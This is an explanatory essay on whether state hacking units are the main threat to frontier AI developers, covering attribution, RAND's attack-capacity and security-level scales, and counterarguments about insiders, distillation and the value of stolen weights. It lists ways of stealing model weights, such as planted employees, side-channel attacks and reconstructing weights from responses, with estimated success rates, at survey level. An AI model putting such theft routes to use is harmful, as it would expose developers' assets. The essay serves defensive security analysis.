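# State Hacking Units as a Threat to AI Developers

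## State hacking units and how attackers are ranked

A state hacking unit is a team that breaks into computer systems for a government. Many belong to an intelligence service or a military, and others are private contractors hired by one. They mostly conduct espionage, though some also steal trade secrets to help their country's companies, and some destroy equipment.

Many security researchers think frontier developers should fear the best of these units more than any other attackers. (A frontier developer is a company or project that builds AI models at or near the best of their time.) Other researchers expect the losses to come through easier routes. Both views depend on judgements about who carried out past intrusions and on some way of ranking attackers by capability.

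A foreign government might want a frontier developer's model weights, algorithmic insights and strategic information. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run the model without its developer. Algorithmic insights are unpublished techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) includes in this category everything from a new training method to a trick for running a finished model faster. Strategic information covers the developer's progress, plans, computing capacity, weaknesses and dealings with its government.

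### Group names and real offices

News reports usually refer to a hacking unit by a name such as APT29, Cozy Bear or Midnight Blizzard rather than by its official title. APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", security firms' term for a skilled, usually state-backed intruder that they track over time by its methods and infrastructure. MITRE, a non-profit that publishes a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, describes such groups as clusters of activity and warns that different organisations' definitions may only partly overlap.

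Analysts start a cluster when they notice that several intrusions are similar, for example because the intruders used the same tools, or used the same servers and targeted the same kind of victim. Microsoft labels a new cluster "Storm" followed by a four-digit number. Once its analysts are highly confident about who is behind the cluster, Microsoft replaces this label with a two-word name. The second word stands for a country (Typhoon for China, Blizzard for Russia), and the first distinguishes the cluster from others with the same second word. By using such a name, Microsoft attributes the cluster to a country, but not necessarily to a particular department or specific people.

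Each firm sees its own customers' networks, so each draws the boundaries between groups somewhat differently. The names are easy to match for Midnight Blizzard, which other firms call Cozy Bear, APT29 or UNC2452, but harder for North Korean groups. Microsoft's list of aliases gives Labyrinth Chollima as another name for four groups that Microsoft tracks separately. According to MITRE, some organisations use "Lazarus Group" for any activity they attribute to North Korea, while others track several groups there. Analysts also revise their groupings. A change log from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense records that analysts had confused Saint Bear with Ember Bear and now treat the two as distinct. Microsoft's *Announcing a new strategic collaboration to bring clarity to threat actor naming* introduced a shared table of names with the security firm CrowdStrike, but Microsoft said explicitly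 that it was not proposing a single standard.

Even a well-established name for a hacking group may be linked only to a whole agency, which contains many offices. Microsoft notes that the US and British governments attribute Midnight Blizzard to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. The attribution of Salt Typhoon, a name for intruders who stole customer communications from telecommunications companies, is even less specific. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2025), a survey prepared for members of the US Congress, lists China as the country responsible and "N/A" for the entity.

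In August 2025 agencies from thirteen countries tried to fill that gap with a joint advisory. But the NSA (2025), the American signals-intelligence agency, said only that the activity "partially overlaps" with what firms had reported under names such as Salt Typhoon. CISA, the US civilian cyber-defence agency, listed five industry names with overlapping traces. Britain's NCSC (2025) named three Chinese companies, which operate alongside security firms, data brokers and hackers for hire. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the three companies allegedly supplied both China's Ministry of State Security and its army. One label can therefore cover contractors with two government customers, so the number of labels is a poor guide to the number of units.

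### How attribution works

Attribution is a judgement about who carried out an intrusion. According to the Congressional Research Service, investigators usually start with the intruder's methods, the malicious software and what that software did. They trace the infrastructure, such as the servers that sent the software its commands, and ask who would have wanted the victim's data. Then they compare all this with outside information, test rival explanations and state how confident they are. *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* (Lin, 2016) also lists human sources, intercepted communications, history and geopolitics as inputs.

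Most of the technical clues are weak on their own, because two teams can use the same servers and one team can copy another's tools. TrendAI, a security firm that has published its method, expects intruders to plant false flags and mimic one another, so its analysts weight each piece of evidence rather than just counting the pieces. The strongest evidence would usually come from the attacker's own side, through an intercepted message or a recruited official. Governments are reluctant to publish such evidence because they may lose the source.

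A 2018 guide from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence, summarised by the Congressional Research Service, defines three levels of confidence in attributing a cyberattack. High confidence means that investigators believe beyond a reasonable doubt that the named party carried out the attack and see no viable alternative. Moderate confidence means that the evidence is clear and convincing but alternatives remain possible. Low confidence means that the evidence points to an actor but has significant gaps. These levels describe how strongly investigators believe the attribution. They are not derived from measured error rates, so "high confidence" does not correspond to a figure such as 95%.

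The survey also ranks public claims by their authority. A court's finding of guilt comes first, then a grand jury indictment, then an official statement. Research by security firms ranks below these because firms usually lack access to classified intelligence. Press reports that rely on unnamed officials rank lower still. Conjecture ranks last and includes a victim's own claim about who attacked it. If an AI developer blamed a foreign government for a break-in without publishing evidence, its claim would fall into this last category.

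An indictment is often the public's closest look at the government's case, because prosecutors set out evidence in it. But it is still an allegation, and officers of a foreign service seldom appear in court to dispute it. Official statements tend to offer less evidence. A study by Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, a German think tank, found that only some governments' public attributions mention evidence, and that few give a level of confidence or likelihood. Lin holds that the victim always faces some factual uncertainty, and that naming the party ultimately responsible is also largely a legal and political matter. An outsider can reasonably put a good deal of trust in a country-level attribution that several governments share and that firms support with technical detail. Claims about a particular office deserve less trust unless an indictment or something similar backs them.

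Attribution also can't begin until somebody notices the intrusion. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, interviewed specialists for *Securing AI Model Weights*, and many of those from national security said that the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A ranking of attackers based on the public record alone would miss most of the strongest ones. RAND instead based its ranking on the resources that go into an attack.

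### RAND's five operational capacities

The scale has five levels of operational capacity (OC), from OC1 to OC5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, also at RAND, reproduce the definitions from the 2024 work.

| Level and title | People | Time | Budget for the operation | What the attackers start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access |
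| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; only the insider has access |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, with skills that include hacking, human intelligence and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, plus state help such as legal cover and interception of communications |
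| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access developed over decades, plus the same state help |

Each row describes the approximate upper limit of its level, so an operation that clearly exceeds OC4's 100 people and $10 million counts as OC5. The top category is very wide because the budget ceiling rises a hundredfold from OC4 to OC5. RAND calls the levels thresholds along a continuum.

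The budgets also exclude earlier spending on tools, servers and footholds in other people's networks. A budget of $10 million for 100 people for a year is $100,000 each, which might cover little more than salaries. RAND makes the general point that one more attack costs a state with infrastructure in place much less than building the capability from nothing.

Zero-days are a good example of what such earlier spending buys. A zero-day is a software flaw that the maker does not yet know about and so has had zero days to fix. Until somebody notices an attack that uses one, there is usually no defence. RAND treats discovering an individual zero-day and having direct access to zero-days at scale as separate kinds of attack. A gifted individual may manage the first, but a standing supply more plausibly comes from an institution that invests year after year.

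The scale ranks operations rather than countries. The category titles are only examples of who might fall into each category, and the resource definitions override them. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, whereas OC5 covers the handful of operations that the most capable states value most. For a sense of the volume, RAND cites a *Washington Post* report that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, though the count is not broken down by level.

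"An OC5 country" is therefore shorthand for a country with a top state unit, meaning a unit that can mount an OC5 operation. Which services qualify is disputed. Even the services that qualify mostly run operations at OC4 or below, so a clumsy intrusion by a famous service is weak evidence of what that service could do with its full effort. And even if some government could mount an OC5 operation against an AI developer, it does not follow that any government would devote one of its few top-priority efforts to doing so.

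OC3 is the odd category because it combines criminal syndicates with disgruntled employees. RAND grouped them because defending robustly against either takes a comparable investment, though some of the measures differ. A senior researcher who decides to steal therefore ranks below a foreign intelligence service on this scale, despite having access that the service might need a year to obtain.

RAND matches each operational capacity (OC) with a security level (SL), defined by the attacker it should stop. An SL1 system can likely thwart amateurs (OC1). SL2 should hold against most professional opportunists (OC2), and SL3 against syndicates or insiders (OC3). An SL4 system can likely thwart most standard operations by leading institutions (OC4). RAND uses noticeably weaker wording for SL5, describing a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations" (OC5).

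The levels are cumulative, and each has a list of what RAND estimates are the minimum measures needed. For example, at SL2 the developer keeps weights only on servers; at SL3 it runs a programme against insider threats; at SL4 it uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave the system where the weights are stored. RAND offers these lists as a starting point, not a complete standard. It also mostly assumes that the attacker is a foreign state working in secret. A developer whose own government's intelligence services operate domestically would have a significantly harder time than the levels suggest.

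A company can protect different assets at different levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a developer that pursues level 4 for its weights but stays at level 2 for its algorithmic insights, because it judges the weights to be the more likely target.

### How RAND built the scale

The 2024 work is based mainly on interviews with 32 experts, alongside a review of published sources. Eight of the 32 were senior security staff at frontier AI companies and six were other senior staff there. Six came from national security posts in government and six from the information security industry. Four were independent AI experts who had worked at frontier organisations, and two specialised in insider threats. One author, Dan Lahav, is also chief executive of the security firm Irregular, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, the firm's own summary of the work. Nothing suggests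 that this affected the results.

RAND worked with the experts to list 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways of getting closer to a developer's weights. They fall into nine categories that range from stolen passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. RAND included an attack if it found evidence that someone had carried it out. Without such evidence, an attack could still qualify if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several said it had happened in cases that never became public.

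The experts then scored the feasibility of each attack from 1 (low) to 5 (high) at each operational capacity. They were asked to imagine a single operation against an average technology company with only the common protections of SL1. If an attack involved defeating a particular defence, they were to assume the company had it. Each score is for the most capable actor in the category. An attack counted as successful if it brought the intruder closer to the weights, even if several more steps remained. A high score for OC4 therefore does not mean that an OC4 team would succeed in stealing the weights of a well-guarded developer.

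Most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks. The published scores are a rough centre of opinion, though RAND discarded any score that documented cases contradicted. RAND then used the scores to assign defences to security levels, generally choosing the lowest level whose matching attackers scored above 1 on the relevant attack. Eight of the attacks scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5, so the argument for defending against those eight depends on what experts believe about states.

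The experts agreed least about states. Their views converged significantly more on OC1 to OC3 than on OC4 and OC5. They differed little over ordinary digital break-ins but widely over physical intrusion, supply chains and human intelligence. They were especially split over direct access to zero-days at scale and over side-channel attacks, which recover secrets from signals a machine gives off as it works.

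Secrecy probably explains much of this. Few people have seen a top-priority state operation from the inside, and those who have cannot publish what they saw. RAND argues that relying on detected attacks alone would systematically understate what states can do, which is a fair reason to ask insiders. But everyone else must still take the highest scores partly on trust. The scores for OC4 and OC5 are best read as informed estimates with wide margins, and the lower ones as closer to professional consensus.

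Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later ran a similar exercise for algorithmic insights. Twenty experts took part, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten asynchronously, and the list of attacks grew to 44. Most participants with intelligence backgrounds thought advanced physical protections were essential against nation-states, while some from conventional cybersecurity doubted that they were necessary or worth the money. The exercise used the same five operational capacities as before.

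## The case that the most capable state units are the main threat

Several writers argue that top state units are the attackers a frontier developer should worry about most, which a high place on RAND's scale does not by itself establish. The fullest versions of the argument come from RAND in 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner in the same year, and a group of AI security specialists in 2026.

### How its holders put it

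RAND calls highly resourced state operations "the apex of cyber operations". Such an operation can assign a team to research a single target. RAND adds that even some senior security experts have not heard of certain state tools, or assume they cannot work. But RAND only estimates what it would take to stop such an operation, and does not settle which models need that much protection.

Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, went much further in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length work from June 2024. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which draws on more than 100 interviews, including some with people who had run state hacking campaigns, calls Aschenbrenner's work an "influential manifesto". He expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do knowledge work at least as well as people, by about 2027, and thought that what followed would decide military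 competition between states. In the chapter on security, *Lock Down the Labs*, he predicted that once China's leaders came to the same view, they would commit billions of dollars and thousands of staff to infiltrating American developers. He complained that the developers were still comparing their security with that of other start-ups.

He wanted developers to protect both their model weights and the methods used to build the models. He thought the weights would matter most later, because a stolen copy of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, would not help China much without the methods behind it. But securing weights requires new hardware and redesigned data centres, so he wanted the work to start years in advance. He most feared the theft of a model that could do AI research by itself, because China could use it to automate its own research and wipe out any American lead.

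He thought algorithmic insights needed protection sooner, because developers were already working out the techniques that AGI would need. He estimated that better algorithms let developers get about three times as much out of the same computing power each year. If American developers kept their methods secret, he thought, their lead could be worth as much as having 10 to 100 times the computing power. By comparison, he estimated that US export controls on chips perhaps tripled Chinese developers' computing costs.

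Aschenbrenner thought private companies could protect themselves against ordinary economic espionage, as some trading firms do. He thought they would need the government's help to withstand China's full effort, including vetted staff, guarded data centres cut off from outside networks, and regular testing by an agency such as the NSA. He cited an unnamed security expert who believed that China could probably still steal the weights after a private crash programme to improve security, if it made the theft its top priority. He answered the objection that such measures slow research by arguing that a 10% slowdown hurts a company acting alone but does little harm to the country if every company accepts it.

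Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) make a more measured case in *AI Security Priorities*, based on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 specialists. They call model weights "priority targets for nation-state intelligence services" and report that the AI experts they consulted consistently described states actively targeting American AI. They also argue that no company can deal with such attackers alone. Some people are already acting on this view. In *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, a co-lead of the SL5 Task Force described a group of about 40 people from across the industry who want to give US developers the option of SL5 within three years.

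These three statements are best counted as one informed line of opinion because they are not fully independent. Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav co-wrote both RAND's 2024 work and the 2026 agenda, and three of the agenda's other authors were among the experts RAND thanked in 2024. Aschenbrenner recommended RAND's work as the best public resource on the subject. Gekker and colleagues also disclose that three of them work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI developers and could profit if developers took the paper's advice. Independent reviewers read that disclosure before they judged the paper.

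### Five premises and three readings

Put together, the argument has five premises:

1. States value what frontier developers hold more than other attackers do.
2. Some kinds of attack are open only to states.
3. One more attack costs a state little, because it already has the tools.
4. Most top state operations never become public, so the known record understates them.
5. Nobody can recall a stolen copy.

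The conclusion that top state units are the "main threat" could mean that they are the attackers *most likely to try*, the *most likely to succeed against strong defences*, or the *most damaging if they succeed*. One of these claims can be true while another is false. For example, criminals might attack a developer every week and fail, while a state attacks once in five years and takes everything. The choice of reading also affects spending, because a developer worried about frequent attempts would improve its everyday security, while one worried about a rare but very capable attacker might have to rebuild its data centres.

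### What the prize is worth to a state

*Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*, an early statement of the view, argues that states would increasingly target AGI developers because AI may soon bring large military advantages and because developers' intellectual property is worth stealing for commercial purposes. Gekker and colleagues support the view with the US intelligence community's 2024 threat assessment, which they say identifies AI as a priority target for foreign intelligence services. The assessment is indirect evidence because it is an American judgement about what other governments want, but the agencies behind it have more information than outsiders.

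It is harder to judge how high a priority AI developers are. Aschenbrenner wrote that the Chinese leadership "probably isn't fully AGI-pilled yet", meaning that it did not yet take the prospect of AGI as seriously as he did, so his version of the premise was a forecast. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that the forecast of imminent AGI rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. That objection is weaker against the 2026 version, which sets no date for AGI, because a government could want the product of billions of dollars of research without having any opinion about AGI.

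*Against Aschenbrenner* raises a different objection, that by describing AI as a matter of national survival, Aschenbrenner makes the dangerous world he describes more likely. Even if that is true, he could still be right about what states want. Gekker and colleagues see a similar problem for governments, which may draw attention to both the value and the weakness of AI assets by publicly declaring them strategic.

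A valuable prize gives states a strong reason to attack AI developers, but it gives criminals and rival companies one too. The premise holds only if states want the prize more than those groups do, which nobody has measured. A strong motive also does not imply a top-priority (OC5) operation. Even leading states run far more standard (OC4) operations than OC5 ones, so if a state attacks a developer, it will probably use a standard operation. The premise therefore supports the claim that state hacking units in general are likely to try better than it supports the claim that any state will devote a top-priority operation to AI.

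### Attacks that only states can mount

RAND counts eight attacks that are likely infeasible below OC4, but its published scores give nine, or eight if the attack must also be feasible at OC4. Elsewhere RAND says "about a dozen". The table lists the nine and converts each score into RAND's corresponding probability range.

| Attack | Chance of success at OC4 | Chance of success at OC5 |
|---|---|---|
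| Getting an agent hired by the developer | 40–60% | Over 80% |
| Using leverage over the organisation | 40–60% | Over 80% |
| Evading physical access controls | 40–60% | Over 80% |
| Armed break-in | 20–40% | 60–80% |
| Penetrating the physical security of hardware | 20–40% | 40–60% |
| Side-channel attacks | 20–40% | 40–60% |
| Reconstructing weights from a model's responses | 20–40% | 40–60% |
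| Deliberate backdoors in access-control products or standards | 20–40% | 20–40% |
| Military takeover | Up to 20% | 20–40% |

"Infeasible" is a strong word here, because the lowest score covers anything up to a 20% chance of success. Six of the nine attacks depend on people or physical force rather than hacking. These six are good evidence that an intelligence service has options criminals lack, but weaker evidence about what its hacking unit can do. The experts also disagreed about such attacks, which makes the scores less certain.

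The rest of the scores show a broader advantage. RAND gives OC3 attackers a better than 60% chance of success on 13 of the 38 attacks. The count rises to 18 at OC4 and to 29 at OC5. The gap between a criminal syndicate and a standard state operation is thus fairly small by this measure, and the gap between a standard state operation and a top-priority one is much larger. (The OC3 count slightly flatters criminals, because it includes insiders.)

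Most of the scores assume only SL1 protection, so they do not directly measure success against strong defences. The case that the most capable state units are the main threat therefore also depends on how attacks change as security improves. A developer that improves its security will first block the attacks that many people can carry out, and the remaining attacks will increasingly be those at which states have an advantage. This seems right as a general tendency, but RAND's experts disagreed about how far it goes. Some thought SL3 protection would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

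Past breaches don't settle the matter either, because they show that strong defences fail but are less useful for showing who is best at defeating them. RAND lists Microsoft among organisations that suffered severe breaches despite heavy investment in security, but the case it cites is the work of Lapsus$, a criminal extortion group. Aschenbrenner lists many impressive intrusions, from hacked iPhones to stolen security-clearance files, but introduces them as the work of nation-states "or less advanced actors".

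### The low cost of one more attack

People often measure security by how much it would cost an attacker to break it. An attacker might have to spend $500,000 to buy or develop a way of running code through the Chrome browser. RAND thinks this measure is misleading when the attacker is a state, because a state can use the same flaw in many operations.

However, each time a state uses a software flaw, someone may notice. If an AI developer's security team finds the flaw, the software's maker can fix it, and the state may lose access to its other targets as well. That loss may matter much more than the money spent, and it is more likely when the developer watches its network closely.

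An OC5 operation can still be expensive even if some of its tools already exist. RAND reports that the US Department of Defense allocated at least $3.7 billion to cyber operations in 2020. One operation at RAND's $1 billion ceiling would cost more than a quarter of that, though the spending would be spread over several years.

Low costs therefore mainly support the claim that states will often attempt standard operations. Frequent attempts also raise the chance that one succeeds. If each attempt independently had a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeded would be 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. Real attempts are not independent, since a defence that stops one may stop the next and a developer can learn from each failure. The same arithmetic applies to criminals, who are far more numerous than states.

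### Operations that stay secret

The specialists who told RAND that most top state attacks never become public were not talking about attacks on AI developers specifically. But Gekker and colleagues write that disclosed attacks are only a fraction of the total, particularly for targets as valuable as frontier AI systems.

If top state units almost always escape notice, the absence of a famous case means little, because an outsider would expect roughly the same public record whether they had stolen from every leading developer or none. Their secrecy removes an objection to the claim that they are the main threat without providing evidence for it. Thefts by other attackers can also stay hidden, since an insider may copy files unnoticed and a company may keep quiet about a criminal break-in.

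Aschenbrenner predicted in June 2024 that American developers would leak key AGI breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period has ended, but stealing an idea leaves the original in place, so an absence of public cases would not prove him wrong. He also thought the secrets could leak through party conversations, which would not require a hacking unit.

Some evidence could still count against the view:

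- **Late disclosures.** The figure of 231 American cyber operations in 2011 appeared in the press two years later. If leaked files, indictments and defectors' accounts eventually cover the mid-2020s in similar detail and seldom mention AI developers, top state units will look less likely to have tried.
- **Government records.** Gekker and colleagues say that the US government generally identifies who is behind major operations, even when it can't prove this in public. A declassified count that put insiders or criminals well ahead of foreign states would be strong evidence against the view, at least as a claim about who tries most.
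- **Realistic tests.** A developer could hire skilled attackers and give them state-like resources. If they repeatedly failed, or if teams limited to criminals' methods did just as well, the claim that states are likeliest to succeed would lose support.
- **Rivals' behaviour.** A country whose developers keep spending heavily to rediscover American methods may not have stolen them. This is weaker evidence, because an intelligence service might not share what it took.

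### Copies that nobody can recall

According to RAND, at least one and arguably two of the most capable models of their time had leaked irreversibly by 2024. RAND cites press coverage of leaked models from Meta and the French developer Mistral, and attributes neither leak to a state. Any theft is more serious because it can't be undone, whoever the thief is. A public leak is in one respect worse than theft by a state, because anybody can download the model, whereas a state has reason to keep its copy to itself.

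So the claim that states would do the most damage also depends on whether they could do more with a stolen model than other attackers could. Other attackers could afford to run one too. RAND put the computing cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models process. But a leading state could run many more copies and assign researchers to improve them. States have a clearer advantage with stolen algorithmic insights because, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, a training recipe is useful only to someone with enough computing power, data and engineering talent.

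Aschenbrenner mainly feared that theft would shorten the American lead. He thought a lead of one to two years would let American developers pause to deal with safety problems, whereas theft might leave them a month or two ahead and unwilling to stop. On his account, the harm comes from the race that follows the theft, and a criminal gang that stole the same file to sell or misuse it would not necessarily start a race. A state could also do great harm without copying anything. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* argues that sabotage would be enough to cause a catastrophe, and in that case it would not matter that a stolen copy cannot be recalled.

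## The cases against: easier routes, small gains and a one-sided list

A reader could accept all of this and still reject the conclusion. A government might not need its best hackers to get what it wants from an AI developer. It might gain little from a theft. The usual list of dangerous governments might also leave out some of the most capable ones. The first two objections conflict somewhat, since an easy route to a developer's secrets matters only if the secrets are worth having.

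### Easier routes

A government that wants an AI developer's secrets may not have to break into anything. Employees already know many of them, former employees take them to new jobs, suppliers hold some of them, and paying customers can query the models. If these routes give the government most of what it wants, it has little reason to mount a top-priority hacking operation for the rest.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues provide the best evidence for this view. The experts they consulted rated weaknesses in a developer's staff and procedures as highly feasible for attackers to exploit at every level from OC1 to OC5. A lone amateur with $1,000 could therefore use some of the same openings as a leading state. These include exposed passwords, badly configured systems, staff who can be deceived, former employees, and public software tampered with before the developer builds on it. Such attacks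 rely mainly on the defender's mistakes and require little skill.

The same experts ranked human intelligence above every other kind of threat, and they included what employees let slip as well as spying. Some of the most valuable insights are short enough to leak in a casual conversation or a conference talk. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of the attention mechanism, the central idea in the design of modern language models, which could leak through an overheard phone call.

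These ratings need careful reading. Each expert marked an attack simply as feasible or not, and RAND combined the answers into a five-point score. A high score therefore shows wide agreement that an attack can work, which is different from a high rate of success. The ratings also concern algorithmic insights rather than weights, and nobody can carry weights away in their head. Miles Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, imagines a model with a trillion parameters, which would fill a few terabytes. A person who wrote down one parameter per second would need about 32,000 years to copy it. (Brundage's own figure, hundreds of thousands of years, is too high.)

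Still, the experts RAND interviewed in 2024 generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk. The defendant in the best-known prosecution over stolen AI secrets was a Google engineer who already had access to what he took. Policy Forum's *The real cyberespionage rule*, which calls the NSA the world leader in cyber exploitation, points out that an insider, Edward Snowden, compromised the agency.

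A rival can also learn from a developer's products without involving its staff. In distillation, a company trains its own model on another model's answers. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from a Washington think tank, points out that this bypasses the defences developers build around their weights, because it doesn't require the weights. For the same reason, LawAI, a legal research institute, objects to calling distillation theft. The Chinese companies that American developers accuse of distillation already have models of their own. The blogger dshr (2026) observes that they need to copy only the abilities their models lack.

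How much distillation helps is uncertain. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI argues in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that it helps Chinese developers but isn't a crucial factor in what their models can do. Training on another model's answers sometimes makes a model worse, and using those answers well is a research problem. Much recent progress also comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from its own successes. Another model's attempts can't replace the model's own, though CNAS adds that a stronger model can still help by grading them. Brundage expects that distillation will sometimes not be enough and an attacker will still want the weights.

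Supporters of the main-threat view can reply that a state may be behind the easy routes too. The Soviet Union offers a precedent. According to The Diplomat's *Why China's Technology Theft Poses a Bigger Challenge* (2020), it placed agents in industrial, commercial and political positions to acquire tacit knowledge, the know-how people pick up on the job and seldom write down. An intelligence service can bribe an AI engineer, who might not know who the buyer is. It can also blackmail an engineer or get its own agent hired. RAND counts all three among the ways of stealing weights.

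This reply is weaker for distillation. CNAS calls the Chinese campaigns "possibly coordinated", partly because three companies appeared to use similar methods, but companies that face the same obstacles may well arrive at the same methods. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* offers a commercial explanation: independent Chinese developers lack the user data that large technology groups get from their other businesses, so they are more desperate for a substitute. The Chinese government could benefit from distillation without having ordered it.

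Even when a state directs an insider, the officer who recruits that person may not belong to a hacking unit. This matters to developers because vetting staff and limiting who knows what would do more against a recruiter than rebuilding a data centre.

### Small gains

Other critics think a thief would gain less from a theft than the main-threat view assumes. In *“Securing Model Weights” considered pointless*, the security researcher Alec Muffett responds to RAND's claim that protecting weights will become more important as models improve. He thinks it will become less important, and compares weights to the source code of AT&T's Unix operating system. AT&T let universities have the code under severe legal restrictions, but people largely ignored them, and enthusiasts passed copies around. By about 1995 Linux had given everyone a free alternative, and control of the Unix code no longer mattered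 much. Muffett thinks AI is going the same way, but faster. Less than two years, he writes, passed between the first leak of a big company's model and hobbyists running a 671-billion-parameter model on $1,500 computers.

The comparison works better over decades than over months. The struggle over Unix lasted about twenty years, while a government that steals a model probably cares about the next year or two. Free models would make theft pointless only if they were as good as the closed ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes closed models as more capable on average and gives this as one reason thieves would want them.

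Stolen models age quickly, though. The most time a theft can save a rival is its lag behind the victim, minus the time it needs to start using the stolen files. Brundage wrote that no leading company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor, while Gekker and colleagues write that a thief could erase "potentially years of technological advantage". Both could be right, because Brundage was comparing leading companies and Gekker and colleagues were thinking of rival countries. If the gap between countries is also only a few months, a single theft saves little time. A state that could steal each new model as it appeared would never fall far behind, but it would need lasting access to the developer's systems. Top state units are probably better at keeping such access than most other attackers.

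Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, describes a different way stolen weights could lose value. Developers can get better results by using more computing power to train a model, or by letting the finished model work longer on each task. If training stops growing at about the level of GPT-4 and all further improvement comes from longer work on each task, a thief saves only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model. Ord says this cost has been falling about fourfold each year as algorithms and chips improve. RAND cites a reported $78 million for training GPT-4. At Ord's rate, a comparable model would cost about $5 million to train two years later and about $1.2 million after three. The thief would also have to pay the growing cost of running the stolen model.

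However, the argument holds only if training has stopped growing, and developers' spending suggests that it hasn't. CNAS wrote in June 2026 that training runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and cited a projection by the research organisation Epoch AI that they would pass $1 billion by 2027. Ord also considers the possibility that developers will use the extra computing power during training instead, and finds the consequences more ambiguous. In that case, anyone who stole the weights would get the results of the extra computing without paying for it.

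The broadest argument that theft brings small gains comes from research on weapons. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that technology has become so complex that imitating it no longer saves time or money. Imperial Germany built a battleship comparable to the British *Dreadnought*, but China has struggled to make fighter jets that rival American ones. In an interview with The Diplomat, *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way* (2019), they said that China should have been an easy case for the opposite theory, because it relied extensively on industrial and cyber espionage and could also learn from foreign investment and an unprecedented volume of trade. Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues (2019) debate the claim in *Military-Technological Imitation and Rising Powers*, published in the same journal as the original paper.

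The Gillis' argument about fighter jets applies poorly to stolen weights, because a thief with enough chips can run them at once, while an air force that steals a design still has to learn to make the engine. It applies much better to stolen methods, which a rival must put to work with its own engineers and data. Timing also matters. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that some insights give an advantage for only weeks, though others might stay uniquely valuable for years.

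Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, thinks that an attacker would learn little about AI research from the weights alone, so stealing them might not help it build the next model. He also doubts that a state such as Russia could make money by selling access to a stolen model, because it lacks the chips to compete with OpenAI on price. A government that lacks know-how would often do better to recruit someone who has it than to steal weights.

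### Who profits from alarm

Another reason for doubt is that some people who warn about state hackers gain from the warnings. Security firms sell protection against the hackers, and an AI developer that foreign spies are targeting can ask its government for help, including help against foreign competitors. Most of RAND's 2024 interviewees worked in the security or AI industry. Yoav Artzi similarly complains in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that the debate over whether developers should publish their weights is largely driven by interests that hide its complexities. Lambert suspects that Anthropic put DeepSeek first in its public accusation of distillation because DeepSeek is a household name in the United States, although its share of the activity was small.

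But an interest in a claim doesn't make it false. Companies that give their models away also have a commercial reason to play down the danger of theft, so it would be odd to distrust only one side. And developers have some reason to keep quiet, because it's embarrassing to admit that a state could steal their weights. Brundage says that companies nevertheless acknowledge that they can't yet stop the most sophisticated attackers.

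It is sensible to discount claims that only the interested party can check, such as a developer's count of suspicious queries to its own models. RAND's list of attacks should be discounted less, because outsiders can examine the real cases behind the vast majority of them. RAND's estimates of what states could do at OC5 should be discounted by an amount between the two.

### A one-sided list

The best-known assessments of threats to AI developers come from American institutions and cover China more than any other attacker. They contain little about American and allied services as possible attackers, although these are among the most capable in the world. Beecroft (2021), in *The West Should Not Be Complacent About China's Cyber Capabilities*, discusses a report that found China trailing the United States in cyberspace, but warns against taking comfort from it. RAND's scale can include American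 services, and some of its evidence for the size of state operations is American. Even so, the assessments mostly identify governments that threaten American AI developers, rather than AI developers in general.

American intelligence services have good reason to watch Chinese developers. CNAS reports that China's security apparatus has adopted models from DeepSeek and others for military modernisation and mass surveillance. Many Chinese developers publish their weights, so there is less to steal from them, but a spy might still want their unreleased models, unpublished methods and plans. There may soon be more to steal. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* cites a July 2026 Reuters report that Chinese regulators were considering limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models.

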